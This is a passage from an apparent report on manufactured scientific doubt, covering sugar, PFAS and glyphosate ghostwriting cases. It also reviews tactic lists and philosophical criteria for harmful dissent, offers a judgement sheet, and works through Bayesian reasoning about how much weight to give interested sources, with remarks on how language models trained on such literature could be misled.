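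In 1966 the U.S. National Institute of Dental Research began planning a programme to eradicate tooth decay within a decade. One of its scientists, Robert Stephan, was developing an animal test to find out which foods caused the most decay, and foods with added sugar were likely to score badly. The foundation supported work on an enzyme that would break up dental plaque and on a vaccine against decay, although government scientists had suggested by 1962 that a vaccine would not be enough.

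In October 1969 the foundation's successor held its own panel on research priorities, and eight of the nine members of the institute's steering committee attended. The successor then sent the institute a report. Kearns and colleagues compared the industry's report line by line with the institute's 1971 call for research proposals and found that the call copied or paraphrased 78% of it. The call left out research that could have harmed the industry.

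Little of what the public heard about this research was false, but news coverage could leave out who funded it. In a 1968 *Montreal Gazette* article about the enzyme project, "These Monkeys May Save Your Teeth," the reporter mentioned a charitable foundation that had paid for the monkeys' building, but not the sugar and confectionery companies that supported the research.

The government programme failed to reduce tooth decay significantly, and Kearns and colleagues call it a missed opportunity. The industry's share of the blame is less clear. The same experts sat on both committees, so the two documents may resemble each other partly because those experts already agreed. The programme also studied fluoride, which does prevent decay. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on one collection of industry papers and couldn't interview the people involved.

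In their next study, *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (2016), Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz described how the foundation paid nutrition researchers at Harvard $6,500, about $50,000 in 2016 money, for a review of diet and heart disease. The foundation set the objective, supplied articles and received drafts. The review played down the evidence against sugar and recommended changing the fats in people's diets. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published it in 1967 without mentioning the payment. Kearns and colleagues saw this as part of a programme that successfully cast doubt on the hazards of sugar.

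David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer, historians of public health, objected in *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?* (2018) that the documents had been read outside their historical setting. Companies routinely paid for nutrition research in the 1960s, and journals didn't yet require authors to disclose it. The Harvard group's own experiments had led it to suspect saturated fat before the foundation commissioned the review, and many scientists without sugar industry funding agreed. In their view, the foundation had paid researchers to write what they already believed.

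Both sides agree that the industry paid for the review and that the payment wasn't disclosed, but they disagree about whether the science would have gone differently without the money. The foundation's letters can't settle that. Johns and Oppenheimer's account doesn't show that the payment was harmless, because a sponsor can influence a debate by choosing researchers who already hold a convenient view. But most dietary guidelines still advise people to limit saturated fat, and it would be wrong to teach a model that the sugar industry invented the case against it. The records support the claim that the industry secretly funded an influential review much better than the claim that it derailed heart research.

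Some historians think tobacco companies learned from the sugar industry. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* makes this argument and discusses Robert Hockett, who worked for the Sugar Research Foundation before he joined the tobacco industry's research committee in 1954. Readers have to separate this documented career move from the paper's main claim, which is disputed, that support for fluoridated water was partly a product of sugar industry funding.

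### PFAS

PFAS are synthetic chemicals that break down extremely slowly. Manufacturers use them in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam, and DuPont used one of them, PFOA, to make Teflon. For decades the public had almost no science to doubt, because most of the evidence was in company files.

Nadia Gaber, Lisa Bero and Tracey Woodruff examined 39 of those files in *The Devil they Knew* (2023). In 1961 DuPont's head of toxicology reported that Teflon materials enlarged the livers of rats at low doses. In 1970 a DuPont laboratory described PFOA as highly toxic when inhaled. Around 1980 the company learned that two babies born to a small group of women who worked with the chemical had birth defects. Two births were too few to establish a cause, but they were a reason to investigate openly. DuPont published nothing about them. By 1984 it knew that PFOA had reached drinking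 water near its plant in West Virginia.

The documents came out through a lawsuit that Robert Bilott filed against DuPont in 1999 for a farmer whose cattle were dying. Bilott obtained a huge quantity of internal records and sent a selection to the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 2001. DuPont told the public that the chemical had no known effects on human health. In 2005 it agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle claims that it had illegally withheld information from the EPA, without admitting liability. Independent scientists appointed under a court settlement then studied about 69,000 people near the plant and by 2012 had found probable links between the chemical and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. The scientists could have started decades earlier if DuPont had published what it knew.

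A language model trained on everything in print in 1990 would have had very little evidence that PFOA was harmful. If it had told a worried neighbour of the plant that there was no evidence of harm, its answer would have reflected a gap in the published evidence that the company had helped to create. A model can reduce this risk by saying whether independent researchers have studied a substance or only its manufacturer has.

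### A weedkiller review with hidden writers

In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup and its active ingredient, glyphosate. The named authors, outside scientists Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, concluded that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans". In a 2015 email that emerged in court two years later, a Monsanto employee suggested that company staff write a new paper and have outside scientists "edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that this was how the company had handled the 2000 paper.

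The journal retracted the review at the end of 2025. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reports that the co-editor, Martin van den Berg, acted after Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, who had studied the paper's influence, asked for a retraction that July. The New Lede's *Citing "serious ethical concerns," journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) quotes the retraction notice, in which van den Berg cited "serious ethical concerns" about the authors' independence and accountability. Most of his reasons concerned Monsanto employees who had apparently helped write the article without being named as authors. He also objected that the authors had relied on Monsanto's unpublished cancer studies although other cancer studies existed.

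Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, says the acknowledgements properly described the company's role. Williams's college investigated in 2017 and found "no evidence" that he had broken its policy on ghostwriting. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, 66 researchers, some with industry posts, argue that the journal should reverse its decision because the editor identified no scientific error (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026). They add that the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, so the company couldn't have shared them, and that later reviewers who did see them reached the same conclusion.

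Some of that later support is weaker than it looks. One review that Borgert and colleagues cite lists a Monsanto employee as an author, and its lead author, Helmut Greim, also signed their editorial. According to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026), the publisher is investigating that review and a 2013 paper by Larry Kier and David Kirkland. The regulators' assessments are better evidence because agency staff can examine the original studies. The European Food Safety Authority concluded in 2017 that ghostwriting would not have changed its assessment.

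An EPA memo called the 2013 paper ghostwritten, according to SEJ's *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a "Ghost Writer"* (2026), a summary of reporting by *Mother Jones*. The agency kept relying on the paper for nearly a decade without telling the public. Kirkland told Retraction Watch that the paper "was not ghostwritten". In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Monsanto in a case about cancer warnings, as Democracy Now!'s *Bayer/Monsanto Wins Roundup Case as Supreme Court Blocks Suit* (2026) reports. That September, U.S. officials said they were expanding their scientific review of glyphosate, according to Gillam's *EPA and HHS Teaming Up on Expanded Review of Glyphosate Weedkiller Safety* (2026).

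The emails are strong evidence that Monsanto employees secretly wrote much of the 2000 review, but they don't show that those employees thought glyphosate was dangerous or settle whether it causes cancer. The International Agency for Research on Cancer called it "probably carcinogenic" in 2015, while the EPA maintains that it is unlikely to cause cancer. The review differs from the tobacco campaign because Monsanto had no agreed finding of harm to attack.

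The training data of a model trained before the retraction would have contained the review's conclusion in many places. In Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025), Kaurov and Oreskes report that the review was among the most-cited 0.1% of academic papers on glyphosate and that most papers citing it didn't mention its origins. Health agencies in the United States and New Zealand cited it without a warning even after 2017. A Canadian government publication had recommended such reviews as the work of "highly qualified professional toxicologists". Wikipedia also cited the review, and senior editors removed notes about the ghostwriting.

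The model would therefore have seen what looked like agreement among scientists, governments and an encyclopaedia, although part of that agreement came from a single paper. It would have seen three academics named as the authors, usually with no mention of the company. Developers can remove a retracted paper from the training data by matching its title, but the sentences that other people based on it will remain. A careless correction could cause the opposite mistake by teaching the model that the retraction proved glyphosate dangerous.

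### What it took to prove intent

As de Camargo argues, internal documents have made it possible to establish intent in particular cases, but they usually arrived late.

| Case | Revealing record | When outsiders saw it | How it came out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Teague's survey, 1953 | 1990s | Lawsuits | About 40 years |
| Climate | Black's briefing, 1977 | 2015 | Journalists' research | 38 years |
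| Sugar and teeth | Industry panel, 1969 | Found 2010, published 2015 | A chemist's papers in a university archive | 41 years to discovery |
| PFAS | Toxicology report, 1961 | About 2001 | Lawsuit | About 40 years |
| Glyphosate review | Hidden writing, 2000 | 2017 | Lawsuit | 17 years |

In 1960 a careful reader could have concluded from published studies that smoking causes lung cancer and that the tobacco companies were wrong to deny it. Because of the delay, that reader couldn't have proved that the companies knew they were wrong. A model in a similar position today should be willing to correct the false claim but much slower to accuse anyone of lying.

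Internal documents can mislead too. A company's files contain guesses, boasts and arguments among colleagues. The email about the glyphosate review, for example, is an employee's recollection 15 years after the event. A lawyer or historian who quotes ten pages out of thousands can also cherry-pick as easily as a sponsor. The strongest cases rest on several records from different people that agree with each other and contradict what the company was telling the public at the time.

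Some of the sugar evidence had never been secret, but apparently nobody had looked for it in half a century. Cristin Kearns, a dentist by training, found the chemist's papers with a Google search, and her team located the foundation's annual reports through a library catalogue. Language models can read old reports and archive listings far faster than people, so they may help find other cases, as long as someone checks what the documents mean.

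### The campaigns nobody knows about

John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor known for his work on unreliable research, told AFP after the glyphosate retraction that there were surely many similar papers, but that they were "very difficult to unearth" without going deep into litigation. If he is right, the known cases are an unrepresentative sample.

American courts can force companies to hand over enormous numbers of documents, and lawyers have the most reason to request them when a product has injured people who can sue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there have been 100 doubt campaigns, 50 by companies whose customers could sue and 50 by other organisations. If documents emerge from 20% of the first group and 2% of the second, the public will learn of eleven campaigns, ten of them from the first group. A model trained on those eleven could easily learn that doubt campaigns come from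 large American manufacturers, and might then miss one run by a government, an activist group or a company in a country where courts rarely release such files.

The missing campaigns may also look different from the proven ones. Executives who have read about tobacco know not to write down that doubt is their product, and a company can route sensitive discussions through its lawyers, whose advice courts usually keep confidential. The same protection covers the lawyers who sue companies. Bayer blames a "litigation industry" for the attacks on its papers and says that industry profits from them, but outsiders have little chance to inspect those lawyers' private correspondence.

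Companies that objected in good faith are missing from the record as well. Hardly anyone searches the archives of manufacturers whose objections turned out to be right, as they did for the sweetener saccharin, so historians know much less about how honest companies talked in private than about how guilty ones did. An honest company that believed a study was flawed might also hire experts, fund a reply and worry about the headlines. Until someone examines comparable files from such companies, nobody can say how many of the habits in the tobacco documents are specific to deceit and how many are common to any business under attack.

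## Criteria for identifying manufactured doubt

Court records can prove that doubt was manufactured in an old case, but a model also has to judge campaigns that nobody has exposed. Researchers have tried to draw general criteria from the cases they know. Public health researchers have mostly listed tactics, while philosophers have tried to say when dissent does science more harm than good.

### Twenty-eight tactics

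Goldberg and Vandenberg started with the tobacco industry. They read internal documents, books, journal articles and investigative journalism, and noted every practice that looked like an attempt to falsify or undermine the facts, including some the industry planned but perhaps never carried out. They then did the same for the sugar industry, the coal industry and its dealings with miners who had black lung disease, the Marshall Institute and scientists associated with it, and Syngenta, maker of the weedkiller atrazine. They added tactics and widened definitions with each case, and ended up with 28 tactics.

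| Organisations that used it | Tactics |
|---|---|
| All five | Attacking study designs; recruiting reputable supporters; misrepresenting data; using exaggerated or absolutist language; influencing government |
| Four | Suppressing incriminating information; publishing misleading literature; blaming other causes; dictating how to measure harm or exposure; exploiting scientific illiteracy; posing as a defender of health or truth |
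| Three | Hosting one-sided conferences; avoiding or abusing peer review; hiding involvement; planning public relations; courting the mass media; making harm seem normal |
| Two | Invoking liberty or censorship; exploiting victims' lack of money or influence; overloading regulators; attacking opponents; appealing to emotion; borrowing authority from another field; abusing requests for data; predicting disaster if the other side wins |
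| One | Altering a product so that it seems healthier; questioning causality despite strong evidence; rebutting arguments that nobody made |

Goldberg and Vandenberg argue that the five tactics in the first row are the most effective and the strongest sign of manufactured doubt, but this doesn't follow from their results. They chose organisations that other researchers had already documented well, and studied no honest companies or scientists for comparison. They counted how many known offenders attacked study designs without finding out how often honest companies and scientists do the same.

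A tactic that every doubt campaign uses can be weaker evidence of manufactured doubt than one that only some campaigns use, because honest critics may often use the first tactic too. Suppose 10 out of 100 objections to scientific findings come from doubt campaigns. All 10 attack a study's design, but so do 54 of the 90 honest objections, because looking for flaws in studies is a normal part of science. Only 10 of the 64 objections that attack a study's design, or about 16%, come from campaigns. Now suppose that 6 of the 10 campaign objections hide who wrote them and only 2 of the 90 honest ones do. Then 6 of the 8 objections with hidden authors, or 75%, come from campaigns.

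Goldberg and Vandenberg consider suppressing information more serious than hosting a conference, which people often do for good reasons, even though they found suppression in only four of their cases. They also advise looking for several tactics together. But many of the tactics cost money, as they point out, so a long list of tactics may partly reflect an organisation's budget. A rich company with an honest case can also afford conferences, well-known supporters and a public relations plan.

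Ten of the 28 tactics rely on logical fallacies, but Goldberg and Vandenberg warn that a fallacy alone doesn't show intent to mislead. Even trained scientists make simple errors of logic. People on the right side of an argument also use harsher tactics. Siegel had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities before he criticised anti-smoking groups for making inaccurate claims. In *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects* (2007), he reports that other campaigners called him a traitor and accused him of taking tobacco money, and that the organisers of an email list expelled him. Stretching the evidence and attacking an opponent are both among the 28 tactics, but these campaigners presumably believed they were protecting people from smoke.

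Many of the definitions also assume that the objection has already been judged unsound. Attacking a study's design counts as a tactic only if the flaws have "only minimal effects on outcomes", and questioning causality counts only if the evidence is strong. A judge must already know the research to apply either definition, so the list is more useful for describing how a campaign works than for deciding whether a scientific objection is sound.

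### Five techniques of denial

A shorter scheme is easier to remember. Mark Hoofnagle, a physiologist, and his brother Chris, a lawyer, developed it in 2007 on a blog about the denial of well-established science. Pascal Diethelm and Martin McKee brought it to a public health audience in 2009, and John Cook, who studies climate misinformation, popularised it under the acronym FLICC:

- **Fake experts:** someone without relevant expertise speaks as an authority. Goldberg and Vandenberg give the example of Andrew Wakefield, a gastroenterologist with no training in virology or neurodevelopmental disorders, who claimed to have linked a childhood vaccine to autism.
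- **Logical fallacies:** the conclusion doesn't follow, as in "the climate changed before there were people, so people can't be changing it now".
- **Impossible expectations:** the critic demands proof that research can't provide, such as a randomised trial of lifelong smoking.
- **Cherry picking:** the critic shows only the convenient results, as the Marshall Institute did with its graphs about the sun.
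- **Conspiracy theories:** the critic explains agreement among scientists as a plot, for example to win grants.

These techniques describe arguments, whereas many of the 28 tactics describe what an organisation does. The shorter scheme is therefore practical when a judge has only a piece of text, and researchers have trained classifiers to detect its techniques. But it leaves out hidden authorship and suppressed results, which are among the best evidence that somebody meant to deceive.

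It also can't distinguish people who manufacture a doubt from people who believe it. Biddle and Leuschner cite psychological research suggesting that a tendency to believe in conspiracies helps explain climate scepticism, so someone who alleges a conspiracy may be sincere. They may also be right. A person who said in 1980, correctly, that the cigarette companies were secretly working together to mislead the public would have sounded like a conspiracy theorist. An outsider to a field can also find a real mistake, and a demand for better evidence is unreasonable only if nobody could meet it.

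### When dissent harms science

Philosophers have asked a slightly different question, which is when dissent impedes the growth of knowledge. Biddle and Leuschner discuss an offer by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that, as they describe it, promised scientists $10,000 for results that contradicted the IPCC's fourth assessment of climate research. Many people would feel that such an offer is wrong, but it is hard to say why. Scientists often hope for a particular result. Many also want money or fame, and this can benefit science by encouraging them to try different approaches.

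Biddle and Leuschner think it plausible that dissent is harmful if the dissenters care only about money or politics. But outsiders can rarely establish that about anyone, and a test of motives would miss people who sincerely defend bad research. They therefore base their account on *inductive risk* instead, which is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. People should demand more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. In an example from the philosopher Richard Rudner, a manufacturer should be surer that a drug has no serious side effects than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

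When a product comes under suspicion, different people usually bear the cost of each mistake. The producer loses if regulators wrongly decide that the product is dangerous, and the public loses if they wrongly decide that it is safe. Biddle and Leuschner hold that dissent from a hypothesis is harmful to knowledge if all four of these conditions are met:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
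2. The research behind the objection violates established standards.
3. That research avoids risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public.
4. The two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

The first condition helps explain why bad science is often harmless. A flawed paper disputing Einstein's claim that simultaneity is relative would waste hardly anyone's time, because no industry would lose money if Einstein was right. By contrast, the climate scientist Michael Mann lost research time to a dispute over the "hockey stick" graph, which he published with Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes in 1998. The graph showed temperatures in the northern hemisphere rising steeply in the 20th century. Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, who were not climate scientists, argued that the shape was an artefact, first of bad data and later of the team's statistics. In 2005 Joe Barton,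 a U.S. congressman, cited a newspaper article about the criticism and demanded details of Mann's funding, data and computer code, and Mann had to get legal advice.

Biddle and Leuschner also worry that such attacks frighten other scientists into understating their conclusions. The evidence for this effect is weaker. IPCC reports have underestimated some effects of climate change, and a few scientists have said they worried about being attacked, but ordinary scientific caution could explain much of the underestimation.

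Without the second condition, the other three would apply to every company that defends a product. Biddle and Leuschner distinguish research that merely reflects someone's values from research that breaks a rule the field has agreed on. For instance, toxicologists are supposed to test a chemical on animals that can respond to it, but some industry-funded researchers chose an unusually insensitive strain of rat.

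Miller (2021), in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, applies the four conditions to tobacco and finds that they all fit. People who rejected the link between smoking and cancer contributed to illness and death, their research relied on dubious standards, the companies made large profits, and the public bore most of the harm. The second condition, dubious research standards, fits less well than Miller suggests, because much of the research that the industry funded was sound. The companies misled people mainly through their choice of subjects and their statements to the press. Someone who checked only the quality of each study would have found no fault with much of the campaign. The date also matters, because in 1947 someone could have doubted the link without violating any research standard, even though that doubt would have benefited the cigarette companies.

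### Which conditions matter most

In *On Epistemically Detrimental Dissent*, Le Bihan and Amadi argue that some of these conditions matter much more than others. They distinguish stable causes, which produce harm in a wide range of circumstances, from factors that contribute only in particular settings. They put severe consequences and political or commercial agendas in the second group. Their two stable causes are skewed research and its effective spread to the public. *Navigating Dissent by Managing Value Judgments* (Elliott, 2024) reports that Le Bihan and Amadi consider the violation of standards the only stable cause on Biddle and Leuschner's list. Effective spread isn't on that list, although Biddle and Leuschner discuss it at length.

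Amadi (2017), in *Epistemically Detrimental Dissent in Climate Science*, uses historical examples to show that organisation and ambition can't be what makes dissent harmful. Antoine Lavoisier and his allies campaigned for the new chemistry by promoting their own vocabulary and gaining control of a journal. Darwin's theory succeeded quickly partly because he was politically skilful. Both men also had good evidence. Amadi adds that skewed research can result from error or incompetence, so its presence doesn't establish intent.

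The tobacco companies clearly succeeded in spreading doubt, but it is harder to say whether their research was skewed. Amadi describes skewed research as work that claims to be scientific without following established methods, and many of the studies the companies funded did follow them. The propagandist in Weatherall and colleagues' simulation wouldn't meet this definition either, because every study it forwarded was honest. To identify these cases, a judge would have to examine the full set of studies, including those a sponsor didn't fund or show.

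Miller proposes three conditions, any one of which is enough to make dissent inappropriate:

- A politically illegitimate process produced the dissent or made it a basis for public action.
- Accepting the dissent would distribute the risks of being wrong unjustly.
- The dissenters use a standard of evidence outside the acceptable range.

The third condition is the most precise. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Miller thinks a 7% threshold could be reasonable for a substance that might be toxic, but a 45% threshold would let through results barely distinguishable from chance. Researchers also shouldn't design a study so that it can't produce an unwelcome answer. In 2001 an industry researcher fed genetically modified corn to ladybirds, and nearly all had died after eight days.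 In the next experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and concluded that the corn was safe.

All three of Miller's conditions count against the tobacco companies, though not equally strongly. Company executives coordinated their response privately and later used spokespeople who only appeared independent, although, as Miller acknowledges, what counts as an illegitimate process varies between political cultures. The distribution of risk was unfair to people who breathed other people's smoke. The companies also misled smokers about the risk, though a defender might say that smokers had chosen to take it. The industry answered one finding after another by asking for more research. If no possible finding would have satisfied it, its standard of evidence was outside any workable range.

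If each condition is sufficient on its own, a sound objection can be condemned as manufactured doubt. For example, after studies found bladder tumours in rats given the sweetener saccharin, manufacturers disputed the claim that it caused cancer in people. If they had been wrong, consumers would have been harmed while the companies kept their profits, so a judge could easily have condemned the objection as unfair. But the manufacturers were right, because the tumours turned out to depend on a mechanism that doesn't apply to humans. Biddle and Leuschner's account handles this case better because it requires all four conditions, and a sound objection doesn't meet the condition of breaking research standards.

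Miller anticipates the objection that an unfair position may still be true, and replies that value judgements influence research at every stage, so flawed values lead to flawed claims. That may be a good reason for policy makers not to rely on such research, but it doesn't help someone who asks a chatbot whether saccharin causes cancer, because the answer depends on how the tumours develop.

None of these accounts requires an intent to deceive. A sincere crank could meet all of Biddle and Leuschner's conditions, while the sugar industry's support for research on a tooth decay vaccine might meet few of them. A model therefore shouldn't treat harmful dissent and manufactured doubt as the same thing.

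### The case against criteria

In *The Fight Against Doubt*, de Melo-Martín and Intemann (2018) argue that no available criterion reliably identifies inappropriate dissent, because each one either misses some of it or wrongly flags some legitimate dissent.

They argue that Biddle and Leuschner's conditions about producers fail to exclude some bad dissent. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who say that childhood vaccines are unsafe, aren't protecting an industry, and drug companies would lose money if the public believed these claims. Even climate denial doesn't fit the conditions perfectly, because it harms companies that sell alternative energy, which are producers too.

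A different problem with the condition about research standards is that the two sides may disagree about who broke them. In the hockey stick dispute, Biddle and Leuschner say that McIntyre and McKitrick threw out a real warming pattern as if it were noise. McIntyre and McKitrick thought that the original team's statistics had created the pattern. A panel of the U.S. National Academy of Sciences reviewed the dispute in 2006 and largely supported the graph, with high confidence for the past 400 years and less for earlier centuries. The panel also said that the team's way of centring its data was not recommended but had made little difference to the result. Anyone judging the dispute therefore had to know how much each departure from good practice mattered, as well as whether one had occurred.

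Other criteria have similar problems. Testing for bad faith requires knowing what people were thinking. Helen Longino, a philosopher of science, expects dissenters to respond to criticism of their views, but then someone has to decide whether a response is adequate and when the community may stop listening.

De Melo-Martín and Intemann also doubt that a reliable criterion would be much use, because it wouldn't tell anyone whether to ban the dissent, argue with it or try to discredit the dissenters. In *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (2014), they had already called targeting dissent "both misguided and dangerous". They would rather make scientific institutions more trustworthy, for example by tackling misconduct and commercial influence, so that bad dissent persuades fewer people. As Elliott points out, this takes a long time, and journalists and officials have to decide what to do about dissenting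 claims now.

Miller concedes that Biddle and Leuschner offered only sufficient conditions, so a harmful case that doesn't meet them doesn't refute the account. But Miller considers an account less useful if it misses such clear cases, and so replaced the conditions about producers with a broader one about fairness. The new condition covers HIV denial, since a government that accepts the denial leaves patients untreated, as happened in South Africa under President Thabo Mbeki.

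But people who deny that HIV causes AIDS say that the treatment makes patients ill, so they consider treatment the unfair risk. Miller proposes using the predictions of whichever side is more likely to have knowledge, and judging this by asking what best explains the experts' agreement. If researchers from varied backgrounds share standards and reach the same conclusion from several kinds of evidence, the best explanation is probably that they know something. This seems right, but a judge must then assess the evidence before applying the fairness condition, and that assessment already provides most of what a chatbot needs to answer the question.

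Leuschner agrees that people could wrongly disqualify honest dissenters, but has since argued that some targeting of dissent is necessary, because exposing manufactured dissent is a way of targeting it and public debate needs that protection. The argument is persuasive where documents prove that dissent was manufactured, as with tobacco. It gives less guidance where they don't, and those cases most worry de Melo-Martín and Intemann.

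Paetkau (2024), in *Inductive risk and epistemically detrimental dissent in policy-relevant science*, keeps Biddle and Leuschner's four conditions but treats each as a matter of degree and weighs them together. HIV denial could then count as very harmful because its consequences are so severe and its research is so poor, even though it protects no producer. An assessment could also change as the evidence changes. But two careful judges could weigh the conditions differently and reach opposite conclusions without either making an identifiable mistake.

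Elliott's position is probably the most practical. Criteria such as Miller's can identify egregious cases, but people will disagree about whether harder cases meet them, as they do about endocrine disruptors or the long-term symptoms of Lyme disease. We should therefore expect the criteria to give a model clear answers at the extremes and to leave many cases unclear in between.

### What a judge has to know

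Sorting the criteria by the information they require makes much of the disagreement about them easier to handle. Each row in this table adds to the information required by the row above.

| Available information | What a judge can assess | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The text alone | Absolutist language, personal attacks, appeals to emotion, talk of a plot, obvious fallacies | Whether the claim is wrong, and whether the writer believes it |
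| The research literature | Missing contrary results, the importance of a study's flaws, broken research standards, unreasonable demands for proof, a critic's expertise | Who secretly paid for or wrote the material, and whether anyone misled on purpose |
| Records of funding and intent | Hidden authors, suppressed results, pressure on regulators, what a sponsor knew | Anything that people never wrote down or have kept secret |

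Goldberg and Vandenberg's five shared tactics are spread across all three rows. A model can detect absolutist language in a single sentence, but it needs the literature to check whether someone has misrepresented data or exaggerated a study's flaws. It usually needs other records to find out how a company recruited its supporters or influenced a government.

The conditions about severe consequences and fairness don't belong in any row, because they require ethical judgement as well as facts. A model can report who would be harmed by a mistake, but its users may reasonably disagree about whether that distribution of harm is fair.

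Language models are probably best suited to working with the second row, because they can quickly compare a claim with many studies. The results of that comparison determine most of a useful answer. With the text alone, a model would mostly be judging tone.

### A judgement sheet

The sheet below has separate questions about whether a claim is true, what the evidence supports and where the doubt came from. A person or a model would fill it in for one doubt at a time, and could answer "cannot tell" to any question.

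| Part | Question | Possible answers | What to consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | What does the doubt dispute, and when did someone express it? | Existence, size, mechanism or action, with a date | The exact wording |
| Truth | Is the disputed claim true? | A probability, or cannot tell | Everything known today |
| Evidence | Did the evidence at that date warrant the doubt? | Yes, partly, no, or cannot tell | Systematic reviews, independent studies, surveys of experts |
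| Evidence | If not, does bad wording or reporting explain it? | Yes, partly, no, or cannot tell | The original finding and the coverage of it |
| Origin | Who first spread the doubt? | A name, or cannot tell | Dated publications |
| Origin | Did they misrepresent facts that they could have known? | Yes, no, or cannot tell | Their statement beside the research of the time |
| Origin | Did they do so deliberately, to promote an agenda? | Yes, no, or cannot tell | Internal records, testimony, court findings |
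| Origin | Was there an organised effort with sponsors and a plan? | Yes, no, or cannot tell | Funding records, strategy documents |

The judge should assess the evidence before considering an objection's origin, since starting with the origin may lead the judge to dismiss a sound objection because of who made it. The judge should return to the evidence only if the answers about origin reveal that a company secretly wrote a study or withheld results, and should then reconsider it without relying on that study.

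Truth has its own line because the evidence available at a given time can be misleading, as it was for PFOA while DuPont kept its findings private. For a doubt that someone expresses today, the first two answers will usually agree, but keeping them separate makes it easier for a model to state that the evidence may change.

A judge should call a doubt manufactured only if the answers about misrepresentation and deliberate intent are both yes, and part of a doubt campaign only if the last answer is also yes. When the answer about intent is "cannot tell", a model can still say that a statement conflicts with the evidence and that its source has money at stake. The model shouldn't apply any of the answers about the doubt's origin to the person who asked.

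The Tobacco Institute's claim in 1961 that recent findings weakened the case against smoking shows how the answers change as records come out.

| Question | Careful reader in 1961 | Reader today |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true that smoking causes lung cancer? | Very probably | Yes |
| Did the evidence in 1961 warrant doubt about this? | No | No |
| Does bad wording explain the doubt? | No | No |
| Who spread the doubt? | The industry's lobbying group, among others | The same |
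| Did the group misrepresent knowable facts? | Yes | Yes |
| Was it deliberate? | Cannot tell | Yes, according to internal records and a court |
| Was there an organised plan? | Cannot tell | Yes |
| Conclusion | Unwarranted doubt from a source with money at stake | Manufactured doubt, as part of a campaign |

A chatbot that receives the same claim today from an anonymous user, with no mention of the Tobacco Institute, may have to answer "cannot tell" to every question about origin. It can still answer the questions about truth and evidence, and those answers are enough for it to tell the user that smoking causes lung cancer.

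## How much weight to give an interested source

Sometimes a reader knows that whoever raised a doubt has a stake in what people conclude, as when a manufacturer disputes a study of its own product. The reader should take that interest into account, but it doesn't prove the manufacturer wrong. Probability theory can help the reader work out how much the objection should change their mind.

### An objection that was coming anyway

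The *Bayes factor* is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues, 2015) explains that a person updates a belief by multiplying the odds they gave the claim beforehand by the Bayes factor. A factor of 10 makes the claim much more believable, 1/10 makes it much less believable, and 1 changes nothing.

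Suppose earlier studies put the odds that a product is harmful at 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. An independent toxicologist then publishes an objection to those studies. Such a toxicologist would object with probability 0.6 if the product were safe, because there would probably be mistakes to find, and with probability 0.1 if it were harmful. The Bayes factor for harm is 0.1/0.6, or 1/6, so the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 1.5 to 1, and the probability of harm falls to 60%.

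Now suppose the objection comes from the manufacturer instead. It would certainly object if the product were safe, and would do so with probability 0.95 if the product were harmful. The Bayes factor is therefore 0.95, so the odds of harm fall only to 8.55 to 1, and belief in harm stays near 90%.

| Source | Chance of objecting if the product is safe | Chance of objecting if it is harmful | Belief in harm after an objection | Belief in harm if the source does not object |
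|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent toxicologist | 0.6 | 0.1 | 60% | 95% |
| Manufacturer | 1.0 | 0.95 | 89.5% | 100% |

The manufacturer's silence would be much stronger evidence than its objection. The figure of 100% is too high for real life, because companies sometimes fail to defend safe products. But a company's admission of danger is good evidence, since it goes against the company's interests. This is partly why Claude Teague's 1953 survey for R. J. Reynolds is convincing.

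The manufacturer's objection is almost uninformative, but it may be true. There is still about a 10% chance that the product is safe, in which case the company is right, as the makers of saccharin were. It is also a mistake to conclude that the product must be dangerous because the company objects. An objection should raise belief in harm only if companies object more often when their products are harmful than when they are safe.

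The same arithmetic applies to a campaign group that would call the product dangerous whatever the studies showed. If the group would warn of danger with probability 1.0 for a harmful product and 0.95 for a safe one, its warning should raise the odds of harm only from 9:1 to about 9.5:1.

A source's past record can give a rough idea of how likely it is to report "no harm" when a product is harmful. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* cites an analysis of 94 publications on e-cigarettes. Potential harm was found in 95.1% of the studies whose authors had no financial conflict of interest, but in only 7.7% of those funded by the tobacco industry. If e-cigarettes are in fact harmful, tobacco-funded studies miss the harm about 92% of the time. Even if such studies would always report "no harm" when e-cigarettes were safe, another "no harm" report from them would favour safety by a factor of only 1/0.923,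 or about 1.08. By the same calculation, a "no harm" result from a study without conflicts could favour safety by a factor of up to 20. This comparison is crude, because "potential harm" is a low bar and the two groups of studies may have asked different questions.

### Four real studies out of twenty

An interested source can be more persuasive if it passes on other people's research. Suppose a product is harmful and 20 independent teams each run a study with an 80% chance of detecting the harm. About 16 will detect it and four will miss it. A lobby group then sends a reader only the four that missed it.

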